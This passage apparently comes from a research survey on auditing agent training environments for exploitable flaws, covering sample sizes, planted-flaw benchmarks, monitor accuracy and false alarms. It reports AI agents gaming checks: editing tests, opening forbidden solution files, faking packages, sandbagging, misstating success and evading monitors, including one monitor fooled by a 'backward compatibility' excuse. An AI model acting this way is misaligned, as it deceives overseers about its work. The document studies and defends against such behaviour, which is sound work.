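| Partial-input baseline | A small one | Only which input to remove | No, but recorded answers help | No |
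| Adversarial level search | A pilot agent | No, but edits need a rule | No, but a solver helps | No |
| Reading the trained policy | Yes | No | No | No |
| Real robot or second simulator | Yes | No | No | Yes, unless a second simulator will do |
| Attack agent | No, an existing model | No | To confirm exploits | No |
| Corrupted reference solutions | No | No | Yes | No |
| Review of training records | Yes | No | Helpful | No |

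Reading or logging the environment needs none of these things, so it is the obvious first step. *Avalon-M1* mentions faults in public collections that a short script would have caught, such as R2E-Gym problems with empty statements and 982 TMax-15K tasks that lacked a program they needed.

*Silent Reward and Environment Defects in EV Charging Simulation Benchmarks* (2026) shows a more systematic way to read code. The auditors checked, for example, whether the simulator scaled each reward input the same way in the reward as in the agent's observations, and whether each penalty depended on the right event. They confirmed a defect only after stating the rule the simulator should have followed, tracing the violation to specific code, reproducing it in a minimal case, and adding a regression test for the repair.

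The reader's expectations limit what this method can find. The collision rule in Habitat looks reasonable to someone who has only worked on video games, and a list of a simulator's settings doesn't show that the simulator leaves out a physical detail such as a screw hole.

### How many levels to sample

If a share p of a generator's levels break a regularity, the chance of seeing at least one exception in n independent levels is

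1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For this to be at least 95%, n must be at least ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p), which is roughly 3/p when p is small:

| Levels that break the regularity | Levels needed |
|---|---|
| 2% | 149 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.001% | 299,572 |
| None | No number is enough |

By the same approximation, if 10,000 levels contain no exception, the true share of exceptions is probably below 3/10,000, or 0.03%. But we can't tell from the sample whether exceptions are rare or impossible. To find out, the auditor has to read the generator's code or change the generator so that it produces exceptions.

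Generating 2,995 levels on a computer may take only minutes. Kadian's team needed about six minutes for each run of their real robot, so 2,995 runs would have taken about 300 hours. Levels also have to be independent, so sixteen attempts at one coding task count as one level if the auditor wants to know how many tasks leak their answers.

An auditor who tracks many variables needs a larger sample. With 200 separate regularities, each broken in 2% of levels, a sample of 149 levels would contain no exceptions to about ten of them on average. About 410 levels give a 95% chance of including an exception to every regularity, if the exceptions are independent. Generating the extra levels takes little computation, but the calculation assumes that the auditor has measured the right quantity, such as the coin's distance from the end of a CoinRun level.

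### Planting flaws on purpose

Even when an audit finds many flaws, its hit rate is unknown because nobody knows how many it missed. Researchers can measure the hit rate by planting flaws and counting how many the audit catches. Several benchmarks plant flaws for language-model agents, but they mostly measure whether the agents use them.

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) had a language model alter the tests of existing coding tasks to contradict the written instructions. One version changes a single expected answer, for example from 2 to 3, while the other adds a copy of a test that demands a different answer. For tasks from SWE-bench, the team discarded any altered test that the reference solution or the unrepaired code could pass. This left 349 tasks, to which they added 103 programming-contest problems from LiveCodeBench.

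The agent's instructions take priority over the tests, so any pass must involve cheating. GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks in which one answer had been changed, but only 2.9% of the contest problems changed in the same way. The team used records of these passes to test model monitors on known cheats. The monitors caught 86–89% of cheats on the contest problems and 42–65% on SWE-bench. One monitor accepted a cheat because the agent had justified it as backward compatibility.

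*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave agents 154 hard contest problems in a folder with an editable scoring script and most of the test cases. It compared three detectors: tests held back from the agent, an alarm for edits to the test files, and a model that judged the submission. Model judges did best. On the problems with clear tests, GPT-5 raised one false alarm and missed no known hack. But the comparison had only 12 confirmed hacks in 308 submissions, and people did not review every submission the detectors passed. Even a judge that caught all 12 could have a true miss rate of up to 22%.

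In three cases, the held-back tests failed to catch a rule of thumb that Claude Code had written instead of solving the problem. The rule passed both the visible and the held-back tests because both sets came from the same collection, which had little variety.

*Countdown-Code*, described earlier for its results on tainted training data, is a number puzzle in two files. One file contains the puzzle and the other contains the test, and the model can edit both. The training reward is 1 if the test passes. A separate calculation, which the model never sees, checks the arithmetic:

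hack = (test passes) and (arithmetic is wrong)

This design tests whether models learn to exploit a flaw during training. Of eight models trained directly with reinforcement learning, only two learned to exploit it. An auditor who had trained one of the other six as a pilot agent would have called the environment safe. Yet some of those six exploited the flaw after first being trained to imitate about 15,600 worked examples, 1.2% of which were hacks. One of them, Qwen2.5-7B, then hacked 96% of the puzzles, while Llama 3.1-8B hacked almost none.

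Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, added a simulated file system to 21 text games and planted four kinds of flaw in it: a file with the solution, a bug in the game's code, a file revealing the opponent's instructions, and a file for changing what the opponent reads. Their program flags each use of a flaw by an agent. The hack rate averaged 17.2% across 12 models and ranged by flaw type from 3.8% for changing the opponent's input to 34.8% for the bug. In an experiment where agents remembered past games, they often played several before discovering the flaw, so a short trial could miss it.

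In a follow-up, *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026) put the reference solution and tests in a folder in each of 89 command-line tasks and logged every access. They also ran four recent models on the two older benchmarks, where the models hacked 78–100% of ImpossibleBench's tasks and at most 2% of EvilGenie's. Of the four, GLM-5.2 hacked the most on the new benchmark and the least on ImpossibleBench. A model's behaviour with one planted flaw is therefore a poor guide to its behaviour with another.

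None of these benchmarks measures whether an auditor would find the flaw before training. ImpossibleBench and EvilGenie test detection in agents' records and submissions, Countdown-Code tests discovery during training, and the hack-verifiable environments log use of the flaw. Researchers could give the same environments to an auditor before any agent runs and count the flaws found, but apparently nobody has.

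Mutation testing measures detection before training, but only for scoring programs. Researchers take a correct solution, plant an error in it, and see whether the scoring program rejects the result. *Measuring the Checker* (2026) did this for programs that run on graphics processors. The official checks missed 16.9% of the errors that were provably detectable. They caught 91% of textbook errors, such as a swapped arithmetic operator, but missed 78.6% of errors in numerical precision, so planting only textbook errors would have made the checks look better than they were.

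*Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) generated tasks for agents that operate several computer applications and, as part of that process, planted errors to test whether the tasks' checks would catch them. The checks missed the planted error in 5,929 of 17,857 runs (33%). Before any agent trained on the tasks, the developers could discard those whose checks caught too few errors.

The detection rate also depends on who plants the flaws. In *Discriminating Fixture Coverage in Agent-Infrastructure Verification Suites* (2026), a set of checks that had passed its own certification caught only five of ten faults specified by someone who hadn't designed its test inputs. No test input triggered three of the missed faults, and the other two damaged internal data that the checks didn't cover. *GameEngineBench* (2026) planted 567 errors across 72 game-programming tasks and used the same errors to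 repair weak tests, so its developers describe their detection rate as an upper bound for new errors.

### False alarms when hacks are rare

The news site OpenTools reported in November 2026 that models catch about 98% of reward hacking in agents' logs (*AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*). The report is very likely based on Hall and Thompson's *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (2026), which matches it in several details.

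Hall and Thompson reused a dataset from METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models. It contains 10,919 records of agents at work, including 103 natural cases of reward hacking and 1,014 harmless records that people had reviewed. METR's best monitors caught 80–90% of bad behaviour while wrongly flagging 5% of harmless records. With newer models added, Hall and Thompson's strongest auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking at the same false-positive rate. They caught around 80% of sandbagging (deliberate underperformance).

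Suppose the 98% belongs with the 5% false-positive rate, which seems likely but which neither page states. If a share h of attempts are hacks, the share of flags that are real is

0.98h / (0.98h + 0.05(1 − h))

For 10,000 attempts, this gives:

| Attempts that are hacks | Hacks flagged | False alarms | Flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 980 | 450 | 69% |
| 2% | 196 | 490 | 29% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 500 | 2% |

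OpenTools gives three false alarms for every two real catches, which would fit a hack rate of about 3%. Actual rates may be lower, since Xiaomi confirmed hacking in under 2% of attempts during its training run. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) found severe evasion of monitoring in about 2% of 8,600 real coding sessions, and severe misstatements of success also in about 2%. These behaviors aren't the same as reward hacking, but they suggest a similar scale.

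If 2% of attempts are hacks, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 5% to 2% for half of the flagged attempts to be hacks. If 0.1% are hacks, it would have to fall to about 0.1%. A second auditor could recheck the flagged attempts. If it had the same error rates and its errors were independent of the first auditor's, 89% of the attempts flagged by both would be hacks at a hack rate of 2%. Two language models probably misjudge many of the same attempts, though, so the gain would be smaller.

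The 98% may be too high for subtle hacks. METR found its examples through unusual scores, keyword searches and model-assisted classification, which favour obvious cases. METR also warns that the share of hacks in its dataset is not an estimate of how common they are. False alarms may also be more frequent in practice, because an honest attempt that fails can look suspicious. *Hacking or Just Failing?* (2026) therefore counts false alarms on honest failures separately, and its main criterion allows a rate of up to 20%.

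These figures are less discouraging for someone auditing an environment, who needs to find each flaw only once rather than catch every agent that used it. If an auditor reviews 100 attempts per environment, an environment without hacks produces about 5 flags. One where 30 attempts share an exploit produces about 33, so it stands out even though some of its flags are wrong. Counting flags per environment doesn't help find an exploit that only one attempt in 100 has found, and hard environments will produce extra flags from attempts that fail without cheating.

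Hall and Thompson likewise consider model auditors useful for estimating how common bad behaviour is, but unsuitable where people must catch nearly every case. When hacks are rare, a small error in the false-positive rate can change the estimate substantially. If the auditor flags 6.86% of attempts, the rates above imply that 2% are hacks. If the true false-positive rate is 4% instead of 5%, the same flags imply that 3% are hacks.

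Reviewing records can also be expensive. According to Hall and Thompson, METR spent roughly $400,000 on model use to investigate an incident in which AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. The evidence included about 1,300 transcripts, and METR warned that its analysis agents may have made errors it hadn't caught.

### Why faults survive an audit

The most common mistake in the eight cases was to test on new examples that kept the original regularity, such as new CoinRun levels, new starting positions in LIBERO and new buildings in Habitat. The hidden tests in EvilGenie and the renamed variables in *Avalon-M1*'s compiler task had the same weakness, although their designers had added them to catch cheating.

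A related mistake is to vary only what seems important. Roboticists randomized friction, mass and pushes for a walking robot but left the inertia of its motors at zero. CoinRun's designers varied almost everything except the coin's position. Listing everything that stays constant reduces this risk.

An attack agent or model judge may also be less capable than the agent in training. Rajan's two attack agents gave very different results on the same tasks, and so did two audits of Terminal-Bench 2.0. The audit described earlier found exploits in 13 of 89 tasks, while *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* reports them in 47, even though the attackers could not read the scoring code in either audit. A model that checks repairs can also be unreliable, as Rajan's judge was.

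Blocking one shortcut often leaves others. Sticky actions stopped agents from memorising Atari games but didn't stop them from following the opponent's paddle in Pong. After General Reasoning removed fixes from version histories, its agents downloaded them instead. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* describes a task that an agent could pass with fake packages, fake processes or fake program files, so blocking one of these would leave the other two.

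Even a thorough repair can leave many flaws. The developers of SWE-bench Pro V2 spent 404 engineer-hours repairing or removing 480 of 731 tasks. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan then attacked a sample of 100 tasks from the repaired benchmark and found exploits in 23. One exploit was a table of the 16 queries in the tests. Rajan wrote a new test for each of these 23 tasks and ran it to confirm that it accepted the reference solution and rejected the exploit.

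Maintainers don't always remove a fault once it's found, as with Habitat's sliding default and the contact forces in Ant's older versions. They may have a fair reason, since changing a default makes new scores incomparable with old ones, but every new user then has to know about the fault.

### Physical simulators and language-model environments

A physical simulator has to be checked against the real world, which is slow and expensive, as Kadian's lab tests showed. A coding task usually comes with a reference solution to check against, and Rajan's checks on SWE-bench Verified cost $14.36 in model use, plus a few hours of computing. But a wrong rule in a simulator usually affects every level, so one repair can fix them all. Most coding tasks have their own tests and files, so the errors can differ from task to task.

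The agents also differ in what they can do before training. An agent that learns Habitat from scratch has to find exploits by chance, so an auditor often needs to train a pilot agent to see which ones it will find. Attack agents suit coding tasks well because a language model can already read files, write programs and recall published fixes, so it can attack an environment before it trains there.

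Instructions to a language model can also hide a flaw in the environment. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, GPT-5.6 Sol opened the forbidden folder in 34.5% of tasks when its instructions didn't mention cheating. A general warning reduced this to 15.9%, and an instruction not to open solution or test files reduced it to zero, although the files were still in the same place. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate rose from 47.7% to 59.8% with the general warning and fell to 16.3% with an explicit ban. If an audit finds no exploits, the agent may just have followed its instructions, and the next model trained in that environment may not. To find flaws, auditors should leave out such warnings or, better, ask the agent to look for exploits.

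Exploits by language models usually leave readable evidence, such as a command that opens the reference solution. An agent that has learned to run to the right in CoinRun leaves nothing unusual in its training record, because running to the right also leads to the coin. Reviewing records is therefore much more useful for coding tasks than for games and robots, where the auditor has to change the environment to distinguish the shortcut from the intended behavior.

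Some newer environments need both kinds of audit. StoreBench simulates an online shop with its own rules for payments and refunds, and the agent in it is a language model. An attack agent might well report the shop's exploitable attendance score, but it probably wouldn't report the rounding error in refunds, because that error earned it nothing.
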